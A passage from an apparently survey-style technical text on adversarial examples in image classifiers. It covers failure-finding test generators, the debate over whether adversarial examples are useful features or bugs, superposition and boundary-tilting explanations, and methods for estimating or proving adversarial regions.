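To save time, the method estimates both totals from the corners alone. With eight settings, the inner and outer boxes have 512 corners between them, so 800 steps would take about 410,000 images instead of 10¹⁸. However, the box can grow over a patch of the opposite kind if no corner lands on it, so a box of correct views could contain a misclassified patch like those on the maps. A box also fits an irregular region only roughly. Other researchers later recovered whole regions using active learning, which chooses each new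 test from earlier results.

Hamdi and Ghanem used the average size of the boxes to compare networks:

| Network | Average share of the map inside a correct box | Ordinary ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception v3 had the lowest ordinary error but the smallest boxes. ResNet50's lead is less convincing, because Hamdi and Ghanem chose the 100 objects partly by how well a ResNet recognised them.

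### Maps of measurable traits

Handwritten digits don't come with a list of settings, so software testers made one. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, built a tool that sorts digits by traits people can recognise and looks for failures with every combination of traits. It works as follows:

1. The researchers rate a sample of digits and choose a formula for each trait. For boldness, they count the pixels brighter than half the maximum. They gave up on smoothness because no formula agreed with their ratings.
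2. The tool divides the range of each trait into intervals. Two traits with 25 intervals each give a map of 625 cells.
3. It converts real digits into curves, places each digit in its cell and keeps only the most failure-prone one. This is the digit for which the correct class has the smallest lead over the best wrong class, or trails it by the most.
4. It picks a filled cell at random, bends the curves of that digit slightly and works out which cell the new digit belongs in. The new digit stays if that cell is empty or if it is more failure-prone than the digit already there.
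5. It repeats the fourth step until time runs out.

Choosing cells at random spreads the search across the map. If the tool always continued from the most failure-prone digit, it would probably produce thousands of variations on one failure.

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was 99.8% accurate, starting from 900 real 5s. Whichever two traits the tool used, it filled more than 100 cells with misclassified digits in each one-hour run. It was most productive with boldness and tilt, generating an average of 7,292 misclassified images. DeepJanus, which edits the same kind of curves without a map, found 43, and DLFuzz, which changes pixels, found 111.

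The maps also showed which combinations failed most. Thin digits that leaned left or had broken strokes were very likely to cause errors. The network misclassified bold 5s when part of the stroke closed into a circle.

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary thin, left-leaning 5s. The tool makes new digits by altering the most failure-prone ones it has found, so it will produce far more errors than people's handwriting would. Some of the errors may also be correct classifications, because a 5 whose lower part closes into a circle looks like a 6, and Zohdinasab and colleagues didn't ask independent judges to identify the generated digits.

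Experts also have to choose the traits, which is much harder for photographs than for digits. Some newer tools extract the traits automatically and use diffusion models to produce the images.

### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The set of possible codes is its latent space. Because the model has learned from real images, a small change to the code tends to change something like the object's style or pose instead of adding static. An attacker can therefore search through codes and get a realistic candidate at almost every step.

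*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into codes and rebuild the images from those codes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided here by a text prompt.

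They used the same search for all three. It starts from a code whose image the classifier labels correctly and makes 25 slightly altered copies. It generates an image from each copy, keeps the ten codes whose images bring the classifier closest to an error, and mixes and alters these codes to make the next 25. If a round brings no progress, the changes become larger. The search stops at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds.

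A latent space can be large. The GAN codes had 100 or 128 numbers, but the diffusion model's codes had 16,384, more than five times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. A grid search of either space would be impossible.

### Why a generated image may show the wrong class

Suppose the search starts from a 5 and looks for an image that the classifier doesn't label 5. It can easily find one by turning the 5 into a 6, because a latent space usually contains smooth paths from one class to another. The classifier then correctly labels the image 6, but the search counts this as a misclassification. Nothing in the search discourages changing the digit, because it measures only the classifier's scores.

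The generator may also produce an image that doesn't match the prompt. A diffusion model has a setting for how closely the image must follow the prompt. Lowering it makes the images more varied, but they match the requested class less closely. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 for the altered ones.

People therefore have to check whether an image is valid, meaning it clearly shows one of the classifier's classes, and whether it still shows the intended class. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge misclassified images from five tools. Two people saw each image, and the results exclude images they disagreed on. The tests used MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The ImageNet images started as pizzas and the others as 5s. The table covers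 only the 5s. The last column for each dataset gives the share of valid images that were still 5s.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST, valid | MNIST, still a 5 | SVHN, valid | SVHN, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | curves | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad | latent codes | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
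| Feature Perturbations | a generator's early layers | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |

On MNIST, 96% of the images were valid on average, but almost half of those from the two tools that use generators no longer showed a 5. On SVHN, Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but hardly any showed the intended number. DeepJanus did well on MNIST, which is mildly reassuring about DeepHyperion's feature maps because both tools edit the same kind of curves. But DeepHyperion deliberately moves further from the original digits, so fewer of its images could be real 5s.

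Software can't yet replace these judges. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, which agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. Both accepted every generated ImageNet image, including some that people saw as incoherent patchworks. Neither validator checks whether the class has changed.

### Which generator works best

Maryam and colleagues had 364 people check their images in the same way. The table covers searches with the larger of two step sizes and shows how many of the misclassified images people judged to be valid and still of the intended class. Each search began with 100 codes, but the team discarded codes whose first image the classifier got wrong. Teddy bear and pizza are ImageNet classes.

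| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion models were the best choice for photographs and the worst for digits, perhaps because the diffusion model used was originally trained on colour pictures. Across the whole table, only 363 of 1,104 apparent failures passed both checks, so a tester without human judges would have counted roughly three times as many failures as people could confirm.

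Testers who confirm a failure still don't know which change caused it, because these searches alter many parts of the latent code at once. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) try to fix this with Detect, a tool that changes individual attributes in the latent space so that a tester can connect an error to a particular visual feature.

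## From 2019: what the network responds to inside the region

A search for failures shows where a network goes wrong, but not what it is responding to there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it is often responding to faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class well in ordinary photographs. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the class, so it learns these patterns, and an attacker can change them without changing what people see.

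They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0,

and it is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes y·f(x) as low as the budget allows on every image. Suppose ears measure +1 on cats and −1 on dogs, while a faint texture measures +0.05 and −0.05. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.1, the ears still indicate the right animal but the texture indicates the wrong one. A network that relies on many such textures can be both accurate and fragile.

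### Training on wrong labels

The main experiment had six steps:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that birds became cats and cats became deer.
3. They used PGD to perturb each image until the network gave it the new class. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value on average.
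4. They labelled the perturbed image with the new class.
5. They trained a second network from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested the second network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

They also did this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine groups, such as dogs and fish. These are the second network's accuracies:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
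|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The training labels look wrong to a person. Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird, so a network that learned from the visible animals would call the test birds cats and score close to zero, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The second network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations, so a perturbation towards "cat" must contain something that photographs of cats also contain. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

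Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the faint patterns from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a robust accuracy of 21.85% at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training on the originals and 70.90% for adversarial training.

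This second result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the new network was again using fragile patterns, so cleaning the images doesn't determine which patterns a network uses.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the random-label version. A perturbation towards "cat" can make any image very slightly more cat-like in ways people could see, and when the labels are otherwise random, even this slight hint helps a classifier predict them. A linear classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-label images. With the fixed rule it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, because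 the visible features in those images strongly indicate the wrong class. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-label result of 63.3%.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images even when every training image is unperturbed and every label is wrong. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this the same way as their own result. If a network mislabels a horse on grass as a frog, a network trained on that label can still learn that green backgrounds go with frogs.

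The most important reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples designed to contain no useful pattern. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the target, each from a different random start, and looked for a perturbation that minimised

loss(target network, wrong class) + average loss(ten other networks, true class).

The perturbation, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, had to make the target network misclassify the input while the other ten still classified it correctly. He then tested the resulting inputs on a freshly trained network and used them to repeat the fixed-rule experiment.

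| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the examples: test images given their true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the examples: test images given the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to call the visible animals by the wrong names, as one would expect. His examples are bugs, meaning errors specific to one trained network.

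Nakkiran also built a problem with no faint patterns. The images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet trained until it had memorised 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, gave a different answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. When he stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

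Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They argued that fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable, because some adversarial examples come from patterns that really predict the class. The title of their paper was therefore stronger than its claim. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since the perturbations from which a network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks.

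In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the fragile patterns are "useful" and called them shortcuts. They gave images containing only these patterns to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. To score each training method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the worst of four training methods scored 0.307 with the fragile patterns and 0.791 with the robust ones.

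That narrows the claim without refuting it, because a shortcut that works on new photographs still predicts their class. The remaining claim is that standard attacks on networks trained with labels largely work by changing patterns that help classify ordinary images. This doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, or that the data are the only cause.

### How often each kind occurs

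Crawford and colleagues measured the mixture. For each network they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in their random start, and checked how much the four networks' average output changed between the original image and the adversarial one. They scaled the result so that 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly reacted, so the example is a bug. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

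| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Many of the ordinary network's closest adversarial examples are specific to it, but nearly all those PGD finds at the customary budget of 8/255 exploit patterns shared with other networks. Nakkiran could find a network-specific example, or bug, for almost any image at that budget, but PGD tends not to end up at such examples.

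The two kinds also seem to lie in different sorts of region. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. The loss also curved much more sharply around Nakkiran's examples. This may partly explain why Tabacof and Valle found some adversarial images in broad regions and others in narrow ones.

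The score assumes that networks from different random starts learn the same patterns. If only one network learned a useful pattern, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The account so far, that networks use fragile patterns, doesn't explain what makes a pattern fragile inside the network. A newer proposal starts from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In work on superposition, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with two dimensions can hold only two perpendicular directions, so if it stores a third feature, some of the directions must overlap.

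Suppose the layer stores "fur" along (1, 0) and "wheels" along (0.28, 0.96), both of length 1. The network measures fur by multiplying the activations by the fur direction and adding up the products. A picture with wheels at strength 1 and no fur has the activations (0.28, 0.96), so its fur reading is 0.28 instead of 0. In general,

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i,

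where a is a feature's strength and v is its direction. The sum is the interference. It is usually harmless because most features are absent from any one picture, and the network can ignore readings below, say, 0.5.

An attacker can make many small interferences add up. If 100 features each overlap with fur by 0.1, strengthening each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the fur reading. Small changes add up the same way in the linear account, but interference gives a reason why those particular directions matter.

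### Changing the amount of interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one occurs less often, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

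They then tested whether making a network more robust changes its superposition, and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

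Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which anyone can calculate the true class after a perturbation. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. The network has to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so its representations of the classes overlap. They calculated the best possible perturbation from these overlaps. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, the overlaps disappeared and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

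So interference can cause adversarial examples, at least in networks simple enough to control. The evidence from real networks is much less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them without changing anything else.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may also make a network discard fine detail, leaving fewer features to capture whether or not interference caused the original weakness. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network, as the theory predicts.

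Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. An attack meant to get a truck classified as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well when CIFAR-10's ten classes shared two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten dimensions (0.16). Limiting the layer to two dimensions also cut accuracy on unattacked images from 89.3% to 58.7%.

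Typical CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions in the last layer for only ten classes and are still extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples, so overlap between the classes in that layer is unlikely to be the main cause. Strong weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting, can bring the overlap back by making a network use fewer dimensions than it has. Interference could also occur in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

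### A boundary tilted close to the data

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an older explanation that doesn't depend on useful patterns or interference. Images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Tilting a flat decision boundary along a direction with almost no variation barely changes any labels, but it can bring the boundary very close to every image.

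In their example, the data has a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Changing the boundary's tilt from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the data. But for an image one unit from the centre along the first direction, the distance to the boundary falls from about 0.99 to 0.16.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s with different amounts of regularisation, which penalises large weights. With too little regularisation, the classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly, did worse on new ones and tilted by about 83 degrees. They guessed that something similar happens in deep networks. Nakkiran's black and white squares are a fairly clear case of overfitting causing adversarial examples, but overfitting can't explain the wrong-label experiment, where a network learned from the perturbations how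 to classify images it had never seen.

### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Transfer | Adversarial training | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile patterns | between networks that learn the same patterns | stops the network using them, which costs accuracy | little help to ordinary training |
| Interference | between networks that arrange their features alike | reduces overlap, which costs capacity | little help while features outnumber dimensions |
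| Tilted boundary | little between networks trained on different images | removes the tilt | helps by reducing overfitting |

The entries on interference and data, and on tilt and transfer, are inferences from the accounts.

All three predict that adversarial training works, so its success isn't evidence for one over the others. Crawford and colleagues found that it raised the average L2 perturbation needed to change the shared patterns from 0.38 to 1.61. Another training method, which seeks parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, left that figure at 0.38 but made bugs much rarer. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training removes the tilt. Adversarially trained networks are also consistently less accurate, which is more informative because removing the tilt shouldn't reduce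 accuracy if the tilt is only overfitting.

The prediction about data is the least tested. Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial training to need more data because it discards some of the information in each image. This fits the gains that Bartoldson and colleagues got from millions of generated images, but it is little evidence about ordinary training. Even the largest network attacked in 2013, which was trained on millions of images, had adversarial examples. That is some evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation, but it wasn't a controlled test.

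Researchers have tested transfer the most. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet's adversarial examples. They also point out that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate samples of data, which overfitting to one sample does not easily explain. Li and colleagues found good transfer between different designs trained with labels, but poor transfer between training methods, even when the design was the same.

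In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred more often the more the data determined the arrangement of features. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when the inputs occurred in pairs, and to 98% when a single pattern linked all of them and the networks had nearly the same arrangement. This is the best evidence that interference is a cause of transfer, but it comes only from toy networks. It is also compatible with the first account, since useful patterns in the data may make the arrangements alike.

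*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers of different designs are sensitive to changes in similar parts of an image. Attacks made with plain PGD transferred between them about as well as the strongest specialised attack tested, but transfer to or from ordinary networks was weak. Adversarial training may therefore leave networks with fewer weaknesses but make the remaining ones more widely shared.

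*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared networks trained to recognise faked images. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors shared an underlying design, and for another, more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. The paper didn't measure the detectors' internal features, so it can't distinguish between the accounts, but it suggests that two networks can share one kind of weakness without sharing another.

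## From 2019: measuring and listing whole regions

A verifier can determine whether a set of inputs contains a failure, but not how much of the set fails or where. Two networks can both have an adversarial example near the same photograph, even if one misclassifies half of the ball of inputs around it and the other only a billionth. Around 2019, researchers began to measure this fraction, called the violation rate, and then to list the regions where the failures occur.

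Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that practical networks are unlikely ever to meet a worst-case standard of robustness. They proposed a weaker standard that requires a network to be robust with at least a chosen probability on the inputs it would receive in use.

### Estimating very small violation rates

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, turned the violation rate into something one can calculate for a large network. Let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the network fails when s(x) is zero or more. If X is a random input from the set, the violation rate is

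P(s(X) ≥ 0).

The obvious way to estimate this is to test random inputs and count the failures. That works well if the rate is 5%, but if it is three in a hundred million, even 80 million tests would find only two or three failures on average. Webb and colleagues instead adapted a method for rare events called adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches the failures in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the set and calculate s for each.
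2. Keep the tenth with the highest values. The lowest value among them becomes the first level, and about a tenth of the set lies above it.
3. Copy the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the set or drops below the level, so that the copies spread out over the part of the set above it.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

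Each full round multiplies the estimate by a tenth. If 30% of the inputs are failures after seven rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.3, or three in a hundred million. The method takes roughly the same 80 million tests, but the final round has thousands of failures instead of two or three.

Webb and colleagues first tried this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers can check this network completely, so the right answers were known for 500 input sets, 172 of which contained failures. Splitting found failures in all 172 and reported none in the other 328. Plain sampling missed the failures in eight sets, even with ten billion tests for each. Sampling took about three minutes per set, while splitting took about three seconds.

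The advantage was smaller on image networks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting took a few minutes per estimate, while plain sampling took about twenty minutes. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes and plain sampling about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work, which is good evidence that splitting is accurate at those rates. Plain sampling could not check the rarest rates. CIFAR-10 needed more random steps than MNIST for similar accuracy because its inputs have more dimensions, so copies take longer to spread out.

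### What an estimate of zero means

If a set contains no failures, the levels never reach zero and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped it once the estimate fell below a cutoff (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and reported the estimate as zero.

Even an amount that small can matter, because volumes shrink very fast in many dimensions. Suppose a network misclassifies one corner of the ball around an MNIST image, and the corner is half as wide as the ball along each of the 784 axes. The corner fills 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so the method would return zero even though a gradient attack might reach the corner in one step. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be wrong when there is a real adversary, who cares about the nearest failure rather than how common failures are.

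The measure is better at showing gradual change. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1 and estimated its violation rate on 50 test digits during training. By this measure, the network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before the training began. Training lowered the rate at 0.2, but the rate at 0.3 began to rise after about 20 passes through the data, a change that robust accuracy could easily fail to show.

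### Proving that a whole region is adversarial

A violation rate doesn't show where the failures are. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier to find regions in which every point is misclassified. Its method, PARADE, attacks one image many times, collects the adversarial examples that get the same wrong label, and fits a box around them. This box usually contains some correctly classified points, so PARADE shrinks it until the verifier can prove that the network gives the wrong label everywhere inside.

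The verifier guides the shrinking. Suppose two pixel values, a and b, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier shows that the wrong class leads by at least

2a + 0.5b − 1.

At a = b = 0 this is −1, so there is no proof yet. Trimming both ranges equally would require cutting 0.4 from each end, leaving a square with an area of 0.04. But a affects the bound four times as much as b, so it is better to restrict a to values above 0.5 and leave b alone. The bound is then never negative, and the box keeps an area of 0.5. PARADE uses linear programming to make this kind of choice for all the pixel values at once. In the early rounds it deliberately shrinks the box less than the current bounds require, because the verifier computes tighter bounds on a smaller box and may then succeed.

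Dimitrov and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each test set, leaving out those that the network misclassified. They compared PARADE with trimming every side equally:

| Network | L∞ budget | Regions attempted | Proved by PARADE | Median number of images in a region | Median with equal trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 53 | 53 | 10¹²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 | 32 | 10⁴⁹⁴ | 10³³⁹ |
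| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 29 | 28 | 10¹³⁷ | 10⁹ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 | 44 | 10⁴⁸⁶ | 10³⁶⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 | 36 | 10⁵⁷³ | 10³⁸⁰ |

PARADE also found regions of rotated, scaled and sheared images. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the median region of this kind contained at least 10⁵⁹⁹ images. The largest network tested had only about 62,000 neurons. The method can't yet handle ImageNet networks because the verifiers it relies on can't handle them.

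The middle of a proved region is also a strong attack. Dimitrov and colleagues tested it against a defence that, like Cao and Gong's, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. The defence kept returning the wrong label over a distance that was on average two to six times as large around the middle of a PARADE region as around the individual adversarial examples. This fits Cao and Gong's finding that moving an adversarial example further past the boundary made it harder for the vote to correct.

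### Why 10⁵⁷³ images can be a tiny share

Suppose the true adversarial region is a box in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, and the proved box is 1% shorter along every side. The proved box contains 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or 0.04%. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the same trimming would leave less than one part in 20 trillion.

PARADE's boxes lose much more than that. The method often fixes a few pixels at a single value so that the others can vary widely, and a box that is flat in even one direction has no volume. The sizes in the table are therefore numbers of images, apparently with 256 brightness levels. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the budget allows each value to move by two levels in either direction, so each value has up to five possible levels and the ball contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images. The median region would contain about one in 10¹⁵⁷⁴ of them.

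The same arithmetic shows that the region extends in at least 820 perpendicular directions. Each value has at most five levels, so a box needs at least 820 values that can vary to hold 10⁵⁷³ images, and the network gives the same wrong label however these values combine. Paiton and colleagues had stopped their search at 50 directions. The PARADE result also comes with a proof about every point between the directions, so it is some of the best evidence against the idea that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets. It does not show how much of the true region the box missed.

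### Counting and listing every failure

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, posed the problem of counting every failing input in a set. To make the inputs countable, they restrict them to a fine grid, such as all numbers with two decimal places. In their example, a network with two inputs fails at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

They proved that this problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Finding a single failure is already NP-complete, and counting them all is generally believed to be much harder. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduced the matching problem of listing the regions. Listing is at least as hard as counting,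 because adding up the sizes of the boxes in a complete, non-overlapping list gives the total.

An exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any misclassified inputs and whether it contains any correctly classified ones. If there are no misclassified inputs, the whole box is safe, and if there are no correctly classified ones, the whole box is adversarial. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in two and repeats the checks on each part.

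We can follow this on the small network from the section on verification, which fails when its two inputs are more than 0.15 apart. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the failures fill two triangles in opposite corners of a square, and the true violation rate is 6.25%. Cutting the square into quarters shows that two of them are safe. Cutting the other two into quarters leaves only two small squares undecided, which together cover 12.5% of the original square (ignoring ties at single points). Another round of cuts proves that 3.1% of the original square is adversarial and leaves 6.25% undecided, so the violation rate must lie between 3.1% and 9.4%. One more round narrows this range to between 4.7% and 7.8%.

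Every round halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided squares. The process never finishes, because squares can't exactly fit a slanted decision boundary, so one has to stop at a chosen resolution. The number of boxes grows much faster with more inputs. Cutting every side of a box once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for an MNIST image.

In tests by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, the exact count took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. They therefore also proposed CountingProVe, an approximate method that samples some failures, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly, then doubles that count once for every cut.

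One such estimate could be badly wrong, so the method lowers each one by about 1.4%, repeats the process 350 times and keeps the smallest. On average, a lowered estimate is 98.6% of the true rate. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds the true rate is at most 98.6%. The 350 estimates are independent, so the chance that they all exceed it is at most about 0.8%. The smallest is therefore a lower bound with at least 99% confidence. Counting correct points in the same way gives an upper bound.

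After four hours, this put the violation rate for one of the aircraft collision networks between 2.35% and 5.22%. This range is more informative than a single counterexample, but plain sampling would have done at least as well. Testing 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate of a rate this size to within about half a percentage point at the same confidence, and a small network can process them in seconds.

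### What 459 random points can guarantee

Random sampling can also replace the verifier's proof that a box is entirely adversarial. Suppose the network misclassifies less than 99% of a box. Then the chance that it misclassifies one random point from the box is below 0.99, and the chance that 459 independent random points are all misclassified is below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. So if the network misclassifies all 459 points, we can have 99% confidence that it misclassifies at least 99% of the box.

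In general, for a share R and a permitted chance of error δ, the number of points must be at least

n = ln δ / ln R.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the network, so 459 points are enough for five inputs or for 150,528. The number of points needed per box grows slowly with the number of boxes. To have 99% confidence in 1,000 boxes at once, we can set δ to 0.00001 for each, which requires 1,146 points per box.

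But the guarantee allows 1% of the box to be correctly classified. In 784 dimensions, a central box with sides 99.4% as long as the full box's has only about 1% of its volume, so almost all random points fall in a thin layer at the edge. The network could in principle classify the whole central box correctly and still meet the guarantee.

Dimitrov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They used an earlier sampling method to find 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits in which, on average, 95.5% of random points were misclassified. In each region, they then examined the corner nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. Fewer than half of the points were misclassified in 14 of the 24 corners, and none were in nine of those. A region could therefore have a high misclassification rate overall but a low one near the original image, where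 an attacker would most like to find failures.

### Building boxes from decision trees

In November 2025, researchers used the sampling guarantee in RF-ProVe, a method for listing regions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The program labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network gives the output of interest, then trains many decision trees on them. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of questions such as "is the speed above 0.3?", so each of its final groups is a box. The program keeps the boxes in which every training input gave the output of interest. It draws fresh random points in any box that doesn't already contain enough, and discards the box if any point gives a different output.

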